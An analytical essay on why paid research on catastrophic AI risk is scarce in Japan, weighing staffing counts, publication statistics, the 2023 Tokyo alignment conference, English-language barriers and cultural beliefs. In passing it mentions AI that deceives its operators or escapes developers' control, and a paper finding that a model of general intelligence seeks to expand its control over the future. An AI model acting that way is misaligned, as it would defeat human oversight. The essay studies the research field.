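# Why research on catastrophic AI risk stayed small in Japan

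## How small the field is, and what might explain it

Catastrophic AI risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause mass death, loss of human control or human extinction, and how to prevent these outcomes. The field developed mostly in the United States and Britain. Two of its oldest organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, date from 2000 and 2005. The field grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly afterwards, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that tallies its organisations and staff.

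Japan seems well placed to do research on catastrophic AI risk. It ranks third in the world for research spending and fifth for the number of natural science papers it publishes, according to *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers*. Its government has worked with other countries on AI governance for most of a decade, and in February 2024 it founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), the third national institute of its kind. But Esa Koskinen estimates in *Case for Funding AI Safety in Japan* (August 2026) that outside J-AISI, there was money for only about two and a half full-time jobs in 2026.

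### What counts as the field

AI safety in the broad sense covers all research on making AI reliable, fair, secure or explainable. It includes keeping a hospital's image classifier from failing on scans from a new machine and removing gender bias from a hiring tool. Most of this work has nothing to do with catastrophe. Researchers who study catastrophic risk ask, for example, whether a system much more capable than today's could escape its developers' control or help a small group build a biological weapon.

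In the 2024 conference talk *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Koichi Takahashi listed bias, copyright, privacy, chatbot errors and fake news among the urgent risks of current AI, and autonomous weapons, biological and cyber attacks using AI, state surveillance and uncontrollable AI among the catastrophic or long-term risks. Takahashi, who chairs the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit that works mainly in Japanese, thought that discussion in Japan had mostly been about the harms of current AI.

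Some research is hard to classify as either catastrophic risk research or ordinary AI research. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, which matters for today's chatbots as well as future systems. Takahashi distinguishes a narrow sense of the word, covering today's models and users, from a broad one that includes more autonomous future AI and the society it would share with people. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is equally hard to classify, because the same technique might help an engineer debug a translation program or catch a model that deceives its operators. Any count of the field therefore involves judgment calls, and existing counts use different boundaries.

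### From occasional meetings to a government institute

Officials and academics in Japan were discussing AI before there was any local interest in catastrophic risk. Academics began forming groups on AI and society in 2015. The Ministry of Internal Affairs drafted guidelines for AI research and development in 2017, with Takahashi among its experts, and the "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI" followed in 2019.

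According to Koskinen, gatherings about AI safety began in 2018 and stayed irregular for about five years. In January 2023 organisers founded AI Safety Tokyo, a mostly English-speaking study and events group, and meetings became regular. The same year, Conjecture, an alignment company in London, and Araya, a Tokyo company that works on AI and neuroscience, held the Japan Alignment Conference. Also in 2023, the G7 held talks on rules for advanced AI under Japan's chairmanship, known as the Hiroshima AI Process.

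J-AISI opened on 14 February 2024. That July ALIGN was due to start what Takahashi called the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. In May 2025 parliament passed an AI Promotion Act that carries no penalties, and in December the government ordered J-AISI, in its AI Basic Plan, to double its staff immediately. By April 2026 the institute had 31 people, some of whom also held other posts. Its near-term target was 60, and the prime minister had told it to aim for about 200, the size of its British counterpart.

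The volunteer groups grew too. Koskinen counts about 80 events related to AI safety in the year before August 2026, and a Tokyo class worked through ARENA, a technical curriculum that many people use to enter the field. But the one annual conference that started in Tokyo moved to Oxford. By late 2026, Japan had more meetings, more groups and a larger government institute than ever, but still hardly any salaried jobs working on catastrophic AI risk.

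### A head count from the inside

Koskinen's list is the most detailed picture of who does this work in Japan. It includes Shiba AI Lab, a research group whose members have presented at ICML and ICLR, two of the main machine-learning conferences. It also includes AGI Hub, which tries to raise public awareness of extinction risk, and TARA Tokyo, the local branch of a training programme that teaches the ARENA curriculum.

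| Group | People | Money for salaries | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-AISI | about 30 employees | government budget | guides and standards, international coordination, some evaluations |
| Shiba AI Lab | about 35 researchers | almost none | technical safety research |
| Independent researchers | about 25 | almost none | technical research, some governance |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | almost none | monthly seminars, governance work, conferences |
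| ALIGN | 6 board members | almost none | monthly panel talks, outreach to researchers |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee | public awareness |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | about half a full-time job | technical course |
| Other groups | about 25 part-time volunteers | almost none | student chapters, hackathons, translation, events |

Without J-AISI, the rows add up to 104 people. Koskinen puts the paid total at 2.5 full-time equivalents (FTE; one FTE is one person's full working time), the starting point of a plan to reach 44 in 2027. The paid work in the list, an employee at AGI Hub and teaching at TARA Tokyo, accounts for at most 1.5 of the 2.5, and neither job is in research. So there may be only one person in these groups, or none, who draws a full salary for research on catastrophic risk.

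Koskinen is a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, discloses this at the top of the post, and labels the figures "estimates by an interested party". They are based on about 120 hours spent on the groups' finances and grant applications, conversations with roughly a third of the people involved, and a public spreadsheet that several others helped to correct. The post also appeals for donations, which gives Koskinen a reason to show many capable people and little money, so any bias probably overstates the head count and understates the payroll. The same person may also appear in two rows, since an independent researcher can also sit on a board.

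The omissions on the other side matter more. In 2024 Takahashi reported about 100 active members in ALIGN's online workspace, but Koskinen's list includes only the six on the board. Takahashi also listed alignment projects by people employed elsewhere. Takahashi works at Keio University and the national research institute RIKEN, and others work at the University of Tokyo and Araya. One project studied when a language model discovers structure in its training data, and another studied whether a society of humans and superintelligent systems could be stable. Part of these people's salaries pays for catastrophic AI risk research, but the table doesn't count it. The figure of 2.5 can fairly be read as meaning that almost nobody has this research as a job, which is a weaker claim than that almost nobody does it.

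### Set beside the rest of the world

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 1,100 FTE worldwide, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Koskinen's 2.5 would be about 0.2% of that. The paper's two lists of organisations have more than a hundred entries, but none are Japanese. Even J-AISI is missing, although the lists include several Chinese bodies and J-AISI's British counterpart, which has a total of 75 FTE across the two.

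The definitions differ, so the comparison needs some care. The world estimate includes work on security, jailbreaks and the robustness of language models as well as work on extinction. It counts staff at organisations, which leaves out volunteers in Japan and elsewhere. Its author found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then guessed staff numbers from their websites. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley said that the group had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the list missed many academics and Chinese groups. Another reader, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people credited to the centre worked on the relevant questions. The estimate could be off by hundreds, but an error of that size would change the comparison with 2.5 very little.

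### Is Japan short of AI research, of safety research, or only of catastrophe research?

A small number of researchers is not necessarily unusual. If Japan did 0.2% of the world's AI research, we would expect it to have 0.2% of the world's researchers on catastrophic AI risk. To check, we can use Japan's share of all AI research to estimate how much safety research it should have, and compare that with how much it has.

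The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts 57,389 AI articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Japanese organisation. That is about 3% of the world total and places Japan sixth. For AI safety, ETO counts 931 Japanese articles in the same years, which is about 2% of the total and places Japan tenth. These percentages are rounded, but ETO's figures for other countries allow closer estimates. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide and a Japanese share near 1.7%. China's 459,932 AI articles are 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million AI articles worldwide and a Japanese share of about 3.1%.

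Now the prediction: 3.1% of 56,000 is about 1,750 safety articles. Japan published 931, a little over half.

Dividing each country's safety articles by its AI articles shows who else falls short.

| Country | AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Safety articles per 100 AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5 |
| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9 |
| Canada | 44,181 | 1,486 | 3.4 |
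| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2 |
| France | 40,424 | 1,159 | 2.9 |
| Italy | 42,216 | 1,047 | 2.5 |
| South Korea | 47,772 | 931 at most | under 2.0 |
| Japan | 57,389 | 931 | 1.6 |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5 |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2 |

(South Korea's figure is an upper limit because the country is outside ETO's top ten for safety articles, where Japan is tenth.) Japan looks much like the other Asian countries here and is well behind the European ones, so whatever holds down broad safety research in Japan may not be specific to Japan. The gap is also closing. Between 2019 and 2024, Japan's yearly output of safety articles grew by 130% and its output of AI articles by 14%, so safety's share of Japanese AI research roughly doubled.

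These figures are rough. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes its definition of AI safety as "very broad" and warns that the machine-learning model used to select articles sometimes includes false positives. The count also covers only articles with English titles and abstracts, so it leaves out, for example, a Japanese law professor's work on AI liability published only in Japanese. If researchers write in Japanese more often about safety than about, say, computer vision, ETO's figures understate Japan's safety research more than its other AI research.

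Japan is missing from ETO's top ten countries for highly cited AI safety articles, where South Korea comes tenth with 99, but it is also missing from the top ten for highly cited AI articles of all kinds. More generally, a low share of Japanese science papers are highly cited. *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers* reports that from 2022 to 2024 Japan published about 66,200 natural science papers a year, of which about 3,160 were among the most cited tenth worldwide. That is under 5%, where an average country would have 10%. Japan's safety articles do better than its AI articles overall. They average 26.9 citations to Germany's 32.3, while its AI articles average 13.9 to Germany's 27.1.

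Article counts give a workshop note the same weight as a breakthrough, so it helps to check Japan's share at the main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where much of the research on the most capable models appears. Nobody seems to publish the exact share, but country rankings give an upper limit. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* ranks countries by the number of author entries on papers. Japan is outside the top eight, and the eighth country, Australia, has 455 entries out of more than 26,000, so Japan's share can't exceed about 1.7%. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* gives the same limit. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) also doesn't list Japan among the countries that sent more than 200 of the conference's 9,954 participants.

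The accepted papers announced by RIKEN's Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) give a lower bound on Japan's share. The centre had 46 of about 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, according to RIKEN AIP (2025). In 2026 it had 34 papers at ICLR and 43 of 6,352 at ICML. This one centre therefore contributed to between 0.6% and 0.9% of the papers, and the country as a whole must have more. The lower bound counts papers and the upper bound counts author entries, so they are only roughly comparable. An older and more exact figure is consistent with them. At AAAI-20, a large general AI conference in February 2020, 37 of 1,589 papers, about 2%, had a first author at a Japanese institution, according to the news report *AI 分野の遅れ鮮明に 世界最大学会発表２％のみ* (2024).

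If Japan's share of AI research is at most 1.7%, as the conferences suggest, the predicted number of broad safety articles drops from 1,750 to about 960, close to the actual 931. Safety research on language models probably needs the kind of people who publish at NeurIPS, while research on fairness or reliability in some applied field may not. ETO's category includes both, so neither baseline clearly fits. I think Japan has somewhere between half and all of the broad safety research one would expect, and most of what looks like a safety gap may be a gap in top-level AI research.

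The Japanese government also sees a shortage of AI research. The education and science ministry (MEXT) ranks Japan tenth in the world for the share of its papers that concern AI and wants it to reach fifth (*AI for Science の推進に向けた基本的な戦略方針*, 2026).

Safety papers at the conferences themselves would allow the same test, but the number from Japan is unknown. Papers on the safety of advanced AI rose from about 0.3% of those accepted at the three conferences in 2019 to about 8% in 2026, when ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999. A country with 0.6% to 1.7% of the total would have 6 to 17 of those. The tally behind these figures sorts papers by topic and by safety organisation, but not by country.

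Paid staff is the best available measure of catastrophe research. Government bodies complicate the comparison, so the figures here exclude them for both Japan and the world. Without the British, European and American institutes, the world estimate falls from 1,100 to about 965 FTE. Japan would have 30 of these if its share matched its 3.1% share of AI articles, and 16 if it matched the 1.7% upper limit on its conference share. It actually has 2.5. Even if Japan's entire weight in AI were that of the one centre at RIKEN, a proportional share would be about six.

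Japan's shortfall in catastrophic-risk research appears under every baseline, while its shortfall in broad safety research appears only under some. Counting J-AISI's 30 or so people would raise Japan's head count to 32.5 and make it look ordinary, but nearly all of what J-AISI has published concerns AI safety in the broad sense. So far it has produced evaluation and red-teaming guides, a data-quality guidebook, comparisons of its guidance with an American risk framework and an open-source evaluation tool, but no evaluation of a frontier model (one at or near the most capable in the world). J-AISI could turn to catastrophic risk, but up to April 2026 it mostly hadn't.

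The other objection is that the count leaves out unpaid researchers. If each of the hundred or so people in Koskinen's table gave half a day a week, that would add about 10 FTE and bring Japan close to the lower prediction. The half-day is a guess, and the world estimate leaves out volunteers in other countries too. Still, 60 people in Japan do research on the subject without pay, so a complete lack of interest can't explain why the field is small.

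### Seven explanations

People in and around the field give seven explanations for the shortage. The first five concern Japan's institutions and its links to other countries, and the last two are alternatives to the first five.

1. The English-language barrier: the literature, the jobs and the funders all work in English, which most Japanese researchers read slowly and few speak with ease. If this is the cause, foreigners and returnees should dominate the field in Japan, and Japanese-language courses and translations should bring in people whom English ones missed.
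2. Rigid academic hiring: universities fill posts in established subjects, and younger researchers live on fixed-term contracts, which end on a set date unless the employer renews them. One would then expect the few academics in the field to be senior people with secure posts, and other new subjects to have arrived late in Japan as well.
3. Lifetime employment: large firms hire graduates and keep them until retirement, with pay that rises with years served, so an engineer who leaves for a one-year grant gives up a great deal. This predicts a field of students, foreigners and start-up staff, with hardly anyone from the big electronics and telecom companies.
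4. A weak presence of effective altruism and the rationalist community: effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and the rationalists are the network around the forum LessWrong, where many arguments about AI catastrophe first took shape. On this view activity in Japan should rise and fall with a handful of organisers, and countries with strong local groups should have more research than their AI science would predict.
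5. No frontier lab: Japan has no company that trains models at or near the most capable in the world, and so lacks the safety teams, the model access and the sense of urgency that such companies bring. Other countries without one should be short of catastrophe research too.
6. Beliefs about AI: Japanese researchers and officials may simply find an AI catastrophe less likely, or less worth their time, than their American and British colleagues do. Surveys should then show lower concern, and offers of money should find few takers.
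7. The allocation of money: enough people want to do the work, and nobody pays them. This predicts many volunteers, few salaries, and quick growth wherever a funder appears.

The need to work in English and the way universities hire affect Japanese scientists in every branch of AI. These two factors can help to explain why Japan has 3% of AI articles and less than 2% of the authorship at the top conferences. They can't by themselves explain the further drop to 0.2% for research on catastrophic risk, unless they affect that topic more than others in AI. They might, since much of the argument about catastrophe takes place in long, idiomatic posts on English-language forums, while a paper on learning algorithms relies more on equations. A subject without professors also has nobody to represent it on hiring committees. Each of these possibilities needs its own evidence.

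The two competing explanations, beliefs and lack of funding, are both specific to the topic, as any explanation of the numbers must be. The 60 people who work on it unpaid, at Shiba AI Lab or independently, are what the funding explanation predicts, and they are evidence against the idea that people in Japan just aren't interested. Yet 60 is very few for a country with as many scientists as Japan, and the several thousand other AI researchers there may find the subject unpersuasive. Beliefs could also be why Japanese money goes elsewhere, in which case both explanations are partly right, because beliefs limit the funding and the lack of funding keeps the field small.

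### How to tell them apart

There has been no experiment, and there won't be one. What remains are four imperfect kinds of evidence.

The easiest way to test these explanations is to check their timing. A cause should come before its effect, and when the cause changes, the effect should follow. Lifetime employment and the language barrier are decades old, and neither loosened suddenly in January 2023, so they can't explain why regular activity started then. They might still explain why it levelled off where it did. J-AISI provides a clearer test, since it grew from nothing to 31 people in about two years. If the lack of a public institution had held back research on catastrophic risk, some of that research should have appeared there or nearby by now.

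Researchers can compare people within Japan who face an obstacle with people who don't. For example, they can compare AI Safety Tokyo, which works mostly in English, with ALIGN, which works mostly in Japanese, or a professor with a permanent post with a postdoctoral researcher who has two years left. Everyone in such a comparison lives under the same government and reads the same newspapers, which rules out many other explanations for any difference. But the obstacles often occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. A foreigner at AI Safety Tokyo reads English easily, and probably also has no lifetime job to lose and is more likely to have met effective altruists abroad.

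Comparing countries helps separate some of those bundled explanations. Germany, which is not English-speaking, has 3.9 safety articles per 100 AI articles, more than Britain. So a foreign language does not in itself prevent broad safety research, although German is much closer to English than Japanese is. South Korea is a better match for Japan because it shares many of the same institutions. But with so few comparable countries, one unusual case can change the result, and nobody has rigorously counted catastrophic-risk researchers by country.

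Koskinen asked people in Japan why they don't get grants, and most of the answers concerned the work of applying and the odds of success. Such accounts can reveal obstacles that statistics would not show, such as a visa that forbids its holder to accept foreign money. However, they come from people who already wanted to do the work and were talking to someone raising funds for it. They leave out, for example, an engineer who has never come across the idea of an AI catastrophe and so would not report any obstacle.

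## The English-language barrier and the 2023 Tokyo alignment conference

Conjecture and Araya ran the Japan Alignment Conference in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023 for Japanese AI researchers who had heard little about alignment. It was the first event of its kind in the country, and it was held in English. The organisers later published an account of what had gone badly, including the language, so the conference is a good place to start testing the idea that English keeps Japanese researchers out of the field.

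### Two days in Kudanshita

The companies wrote on the event's website that AI safety research in Japan and in the West had developed mostly separately. They wanted to bring alignment researchers from Britain and the United States together with Japanese AI researchers and entrepreneurs. According to Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, the company's staff had met researchers on earlier trips to Japan who were curious about alignment, and planned an event for 30 to 40 people. At best, they thought, it would start a conversation that continued in Japan without them. A middling result would be meeting two or three sharp researchers eager to work on alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that grew out of effective altruism, covered the event's costs and some of the travel.

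The agenda had four parts:

- Saturday morning was for basics. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, talked with Araya's chief executive, Ryota Kanai. A half-hour introduction to alignment and a half-hour overview of Japanese safety research followed.
- On Saturday afternoon participants raised the questions they still had and split into groups by theme.
- Sunday morning belonged to the participants, with talks in one room and open discussion in another. Kanai was down to speak on consciousness and intelligence, and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, on the arguments for expecting misaligned AI.
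- Sunday afternoon was supposed to produce plans, with sessions on research proposals, careers, funding and the future of AI safety in Japan.

Sixty-five people took part: 27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. The organisers ran out of room and turned several people away. Some Japanese researchers at RIKEN who had shown interest went to an internal RIKEN event that weekend instead.

In a survey after the event, 91% of respondents said they would recommend the conference to a friend. Respondents rated networking as the most valuable part. Nearly all the respondents from Japan said they knew more about alignment than before, and most respondents said they felt a sense of urgency and wanted to direct their research towards the problem. Western participants tended to find the event less useful, and one did not find it useful at all. The respondents were all invited guests, and Conjecture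 did not publish how many guests answered the survey.

After the conference, two effective altruism organisers, Anneke Pogarell and Moon Nagai, set up a Slack channel with other participants, and it soon had nearly 150 members. A few people began translating texts on alignment into Japanese. Conjecture started discussing projects with two researchers. Araya hired at least one person to work on alignment full-time, which matters in a country with so few paid jobs in the field.

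It's hard to know how much credit the conference deserves. OpenAI released GPT-4 two days after it ended, and interest in AI risk rose in many countries that spring. Some of those 150 people would probably have found each other anyway.

### Lost in "alignment"

Everyone at the conference spoke English, though some were much more comfortable in it than others. Conjecture concluded that presenters should have spoken more slowly, used less technical language and put Japanese on the slides where possible, and that the conference needed more bilingual guests who already understood the Western arguments. Participants found the introductory talk especially difficult because it was too quick and too technical, and they wanted more of the history of the idea. Some of this has little to do with Japanese, since a rushed technical talk also loses newcomers who are native English speakers. The organisers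 also encountered different assumptions about whether people and very capable machines could live together, which better slides wouldn't have changed.

Researchers who couldn't follow two days of English discussion had little reason to attend the conference. The organisers therefore saw the difficulties of people with fairly good English, and the barrier must be higher for everyone else.

Conference participants also discussed the word "alignment" at length and thought it translated poorly. They said this made it harder to grasp what a "misaligned" AI system would be, and some worried that it would slow the growth of a Japanese alignment community. Japanese writers on AI mostly use the English word spelled in Japanese script, *araimento*, which drivers may know as a term for the angle of a car's wheels. A newcomer can't tell from the word that it concerns what an AI system is trying to do,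 and may take "misaligned" to mean that a part needs adjusting.

The organisers seem to have expected some confusion, because they had prepared a memo in Japanese and English on the difference between AI safety and AI alignment. But one confusing term probably does little harm. English speakers have to learn the technical meaning too, and a sentence or two of explanation is usually enough. People joined ALIGN even though its founders had put "Alignment" in its name.

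### How good is Japanese researchers' English?

The usual evidence on English proficiency in Japan is the EF English Proficiency Index, a yearly ranking from the language-school company Education First (EF). In the 2026 edition, Japan ranks 86th of 117 countries and regions, scoring 450 out of 800 against a world average of 485. Ginanjar (2026) reports these figures in *Kemampuan Bahasa Inggris Anak Muda Jepang Terus Menurun, Usia 18-20 Tahun Terendah*, an Indonesian newspaper article based on a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo. Japan ranks 14th of 24 in Asia, well below Malaysia, the Philippines, South Korea and China.

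Japan's score rose by four points, which moved it from EF's "very low" band to "low", and it climbed ten places in the ranking. EF (2025) ranked 123 countries and regions the year before, so Japan may have gained some of those places because others dropped off the list.

The index's larger weakness is that the 2.3 million adults whose EF test results it uses are not a random sample of their countries. If keen students take the test in one country and companies send reluctant employees to take it in another, the ranking partly compares two kinds of test-taker. EF also sells English courses. A gap as wide as the one between Japan and Germany, which came fourth, is probably real, but a rise of four points could easily be noise. The index also doesn't directly measure the English of AI researchers, who read it for work.

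Japanese test-takers aged 18 to 20 scored lowest of all the age groups, and their results have fallen significantly since 2015. Those aged 31 to 40 scored highest. Ginanjar reports EF's view that training and regular exposure to English at work probably help the older groups. If the pattern holds for science students, their English is weakest at the age when student groups and introductory courses try to recruit them.

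The best data on researchers themselves come from environmental science. In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities, including 294 Japanese, who had all published at least one first-author paper in English. The survey asked, for example, how many minutes they had spent on the last English paper they read, and how many it would have taken in their first language. To separate the effects of English proficiency and national income, the team grouped the nationalities by income and by their level in EF's index. Japan was the only rich country in the low-English group, which also contained Bangladesh and Nepal.

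| Cost of working in English | Native speakers | Moderate-English nationalities | Low-English nationalities, including Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | – | 47% | 91% |
| Extra time to write a first draft | – | 51% | 30% |
| Extra time to prepare a talk | – | 94% | 38% |
| Have had a paper rejected because of its English | 14% | 38% | 36% |
| Regularly asked to improve the English in revision | 3% | 43% | 43% |

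The figures for reading, writing and rejection are for researchers with a single English paper, and the extra time is relative to native English speakers. These researchers would read faster than native English speakers if they could read in their own language, so they aren't slow readers in general. The team estimated that the extra reading time could take a doctoral student up to 19 working days a year.

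These burdens are large, but applying the table to Japan requires some care. Japanese respondents make up about three-fifths of the low-English group, and the published medians don't separate them from the other two nationalities. The times are the respondents' own estimates. Researchers who gave up before publishing anything in English are missing, so the true burden may be greater. Oddly, the moderate group needed more extra time than the low group for writing and for talks. The margins of error overlap, so this could be chance, but it suggests that a country's place in EF's index is a poor guide to how long its scientists spend on a draft.

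### Reading, talking and applying

English could keep someone out of catastrophic AI risk research in three ways, and the evidence for them isn't equally good.

The language barrier first affects reading. The literature on catastrophic AI risk is in English, and a Japanese newcomer might need nearly twice as long to get through it as an American one. That could keep busy people from finishing a long essay on a subject nobody at work has asked them to study. But the main literature in all of machine learning is in English, and Japanese researchers keep up with it well enough to publish at the leading conferences. Reading could explain why catastrophe research is so much scarcer only if its literature were much harder or less rewarding to read than that of ordinary machine learning. It may be somewhat harder, since forum posts on the subject are full of in-jokes and references to older posts.

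Speaking English is a more likely barrier than writing it. An author has weeks to write a paper and can pay someone to correct it, as Japanese scientists tended to do in the survey by Amano and colleagues. As researchers gain experience, they stop needing extra time to write in English, but they still need it to prepare talks. About 30% of early-career Japanese and Spanish respondents often or always skipped English-language conferences because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks. In the low-English group, over 65% of early-career researchers often or always struggled to explain their work confidently in English.

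This is not unique to Japan. Speaking is the weakest English skill worldwide, and in France the average speaking score is 81 points below the reading score, according to EF's announcement of its latest index, carried in Les News Eco's *Le baromètre du niveau d'anglais à travers le monde* (2026). In late 2023, organisers in Japan described a similar problem, saying that most Japanese people don't feel comfortable discussing complex topics in English, according to *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem* (Siddiqui, Lau and colleagues, 2023), a survey of effective altruism groups in the region.

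The language barrier matters more in research on catastrophic AI risk, a young field that grew out of forums and workshops. A machine-learning researcher can build a career on papers, whose grammar a co-author can fix. Someone who wants to be taken seriously on AI catastrophe has often had to argue about it in comment threads that move on within a day, or over dinner at a workshop. This informal debate probably demands better English than papers do. The evidence is indirect, though, since nobody seems to have counted how many Japanese researchers take part in the English-language forums or compared them with those who publish at NeurIPS. Machine-learning researchers also have to give talks and meet people, so part of this disadvantage is already reflected in Japan's low share of the main conferences.

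The third way is through foreign jobs and grants, though the evidence for it is thin. Some participants in the 2023 conference planned to apply for grants to do independent research, while others told Conjecture that they still didn't know where to go for funding. All of them spoke English, so the second group lacked information or contacts. The effort of applying put off many of the people Koskinen asked, and English surely adds to that effort. An editor can also help less with an interview than with a written proposal.

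Jobs abroad also complicate the prediction. A Japanese researcher whose English is good enough for a lab in London or San Francisco may well move there, and would then no longer be counted as part of the field in Japan. Better English could therefore increase the number of Japanese researchers in the field while reducing the number who work in Tokyo.

### Would fluent English have been enough?

Paid research on catastrophic AI risk in Japan would have to be about two and a half to six times larger to match Japan's share of the main machine-learning conferences. Those conferences also run in English, so the comparison already includes the effect of English on Japanese machine learning. To explain the whole gap, English would have to reduce catastrophic-risk research by that much more than it reduces machine-learning research in general. A preference for papers over live argument might account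 for the lower end of the range. The upper end would require the language to keep away most of the people who would otherwise do the work.

Two Tokyo groups allow a more direct comparison. AI Safety Tokyo's seminar invitation page, *勉強会しませんか* (roughly, "Shall we study together?"), explains in Japanese that its meetings are in English and that ALIGN runs study groups in Japanese. AI Safety Tokyo's regulars can therefore discuss a technical paper in English, while ALIGN's study groups serve people who would rather not. If English were the main barrier to paid work for Japanese groups, AI Safety Tokyo should have more money for salaries than ALIGN, but both have almost none.

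Two groups are a tiny sample, and other obstacles, such as visa rules, may hide the effect of language. Still, fluent English hasn't been enough.

The two groups are also in contact. At an AI Safety Tokyo seminar, Yusuke Hayashi of ALIGN presented a paper he wrote with Takahashi. They analysed a theoretical model of general intelligence and concluded that it naturally tries to expand its control over the future. This topic is close to the centre of catastrophic risk research, and the work came from the group that mostly speaks Japanese. Some of ALIGN's researchers can therefore take part in the English-language field.

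Comparisons with other Asian countries only weakly support the language explanation. South Korea and China both rank well above Japan in EF's index, but relative to the size of their AI research, they publish about as few safety articles as Japan does. India, where universities teach most science in English, publishes even fewer. These comparisons cover AI safety broadly, so they can't show conclusively whether language held back research on catastrophic risk, but they make it seem unlikely that better English alone would have moved many Japanese researchers into safety.

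### What changed once people could do it in Japanese

If language was keeping people out, offering the same activities in Japanese should have helped some of them take part. Several Japanese versions appeared within about a year of the conference. By late 2023, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, organisers had run the first introductory course on effective altruism in Japanese and the first Japanese study group on the fundamentals of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can). The complete handbook of effective altruism was online in Japanese, and Open Philanthropy, an American foundation and a main funder of work on AI risk, was paying a team of translators.

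ALIGN followed, with discussions and study groups in Japanese. Its 100 or so active members in 2024 are the best sign that language matters, because many of them would probably not have joined a group that met in English. If few of the members Koskinen left out of ALIGN's row appear elsewhere in the list, including them would nearly double the count of people in Japan who take some part in the field.

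That doesn't prove the language barrier mattered, because there was no English-language version of ALIGN for comparison. ALIGN's founders also had posts at well-known institutions, and a professor's invitation may attract people in any language. An active member of an online workspace might be designing experiments or only reading messages.

The Japanese-language channels haven't created many jobs. After the conference, Conjecture described two possible futures: a few bright students and companies would go on chatting about alignment without adding much to the field, or the conversation would grow and lead to valuable research. The regular events and conference papers of 2026 look more like the second, but hardly anyone was being paid for the work. Language helps explain how many people in Japan hear about the subject and join in, but much less about why those who have joined can't make a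 living from it, since they have already got past the barrier.

### Machine translation in 2026

Machine translation is much better now than it was at the time of the conference. A researcher in Osaka can have a language model translate a long forum post into good Japanese in a few seconds, then draft a reply in Japanese and have the model translate it into clean English. For researchers who use these tools, the extra reading time that Amano and colleagues measured in 2023 should be much shorter, and far fewer papers should be rejected for their grammar. No one seems to have measured either change.

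Companies that teach or test English say learning it is still worthwhile. EF accepted in 2025 that AI translation widens access to research from other countries, but argued that AI can't reproduce the spontaneity, humour and emotion of human conversation, and that the delay makes translated talk feel unnatural. In a survey of more than 1,300 personnel managers in 17 countries, about six in ten said AI can't make up for weak English, according to ETS's *81% of Global Employers Say AI Is Increasing the Need for English* (2026). In Japan, 89% said adopting AI increases the need for English (Shiozaki, *Eighty-nine percent of HR leaders in Japan*, 2026). ETS owns the TOEIC, an English test that many Japanese employers use, so it has an interest in that answer. The managers were also thinking about office work, and a mistranslated business phone call may matter more than a slightly odd sentence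 in a forum comment.

Written English was probably a minor obstacle to research on catastrophic risk by 2026, whatever it had been in 2018. If it had been the main obstacle, paid research should have grown as the barrier shrank, but it stayed close to zero. Volunteering did grow, but many other developments in the same years could have attracted volunteers, above all the progress of AI itself. Translation still helps least in live conversation, and participants in 2023 rated meeting people as the most valuable part of the conference.

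## Beliefs about AI as a rival explanation

Many people in and around catastrophic AI risk research in Japan say the field has stayed small because people there expect to live in harmony with AI and so worry less about losing control of it. A senior researcher from RIKEN voiced a similar view at the 2023 Tokyo conference, in a disagreement that had little to do with English. According to Conjecture, the researcher remarked that "it is obviously impossible to control a superintelligence, but living alongside one seems possible". Most people who study catastrophic AI risk see the first half of that remark as a reason for alarm.

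Hiroshi Yamakawa has given the fullest version of this explanation. He is a director of ALIGN, a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo and chair of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit that promotes brain-inspired general AI. He replied to Shoka Kadoi's LessWrong question *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan* (2023) with a list of reasons to explain why Japan is passive in discussions of existential risk (risk to humanity's survival).

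### Yamakawa's eight reasons

Yamakawa calls the first four reasons cultural, the next two psychological and the last two international.

- Coexistence with AI: polytheism and AI-friendly anime encourage people to see AI as a partner, so they underestimate the danger.
- Deference to superiors: *sontaku* means guessing what a superior wants and acting on the guess. People who do this avoid raising a risk that their seniors haven't raised.
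- A preference for the concrete: people would rather discuss a specific situation, such as a proposed rule, than an abstract threat.
- Agile governance: the government likes flexible rules that it can revise, which tends to delay action on long-term risks.
- Doubt that human-level AI is feasible: people don't understand how fast the technology is advancing or how much it could change.
- The size of the risk: extinction is so large that people have trouble treating it as a real problem.
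- Language: most of the discussion is in English.
- Low expectations abroad: other countries expect little from Japan because it has been weak in both AI technology and risk strategy.

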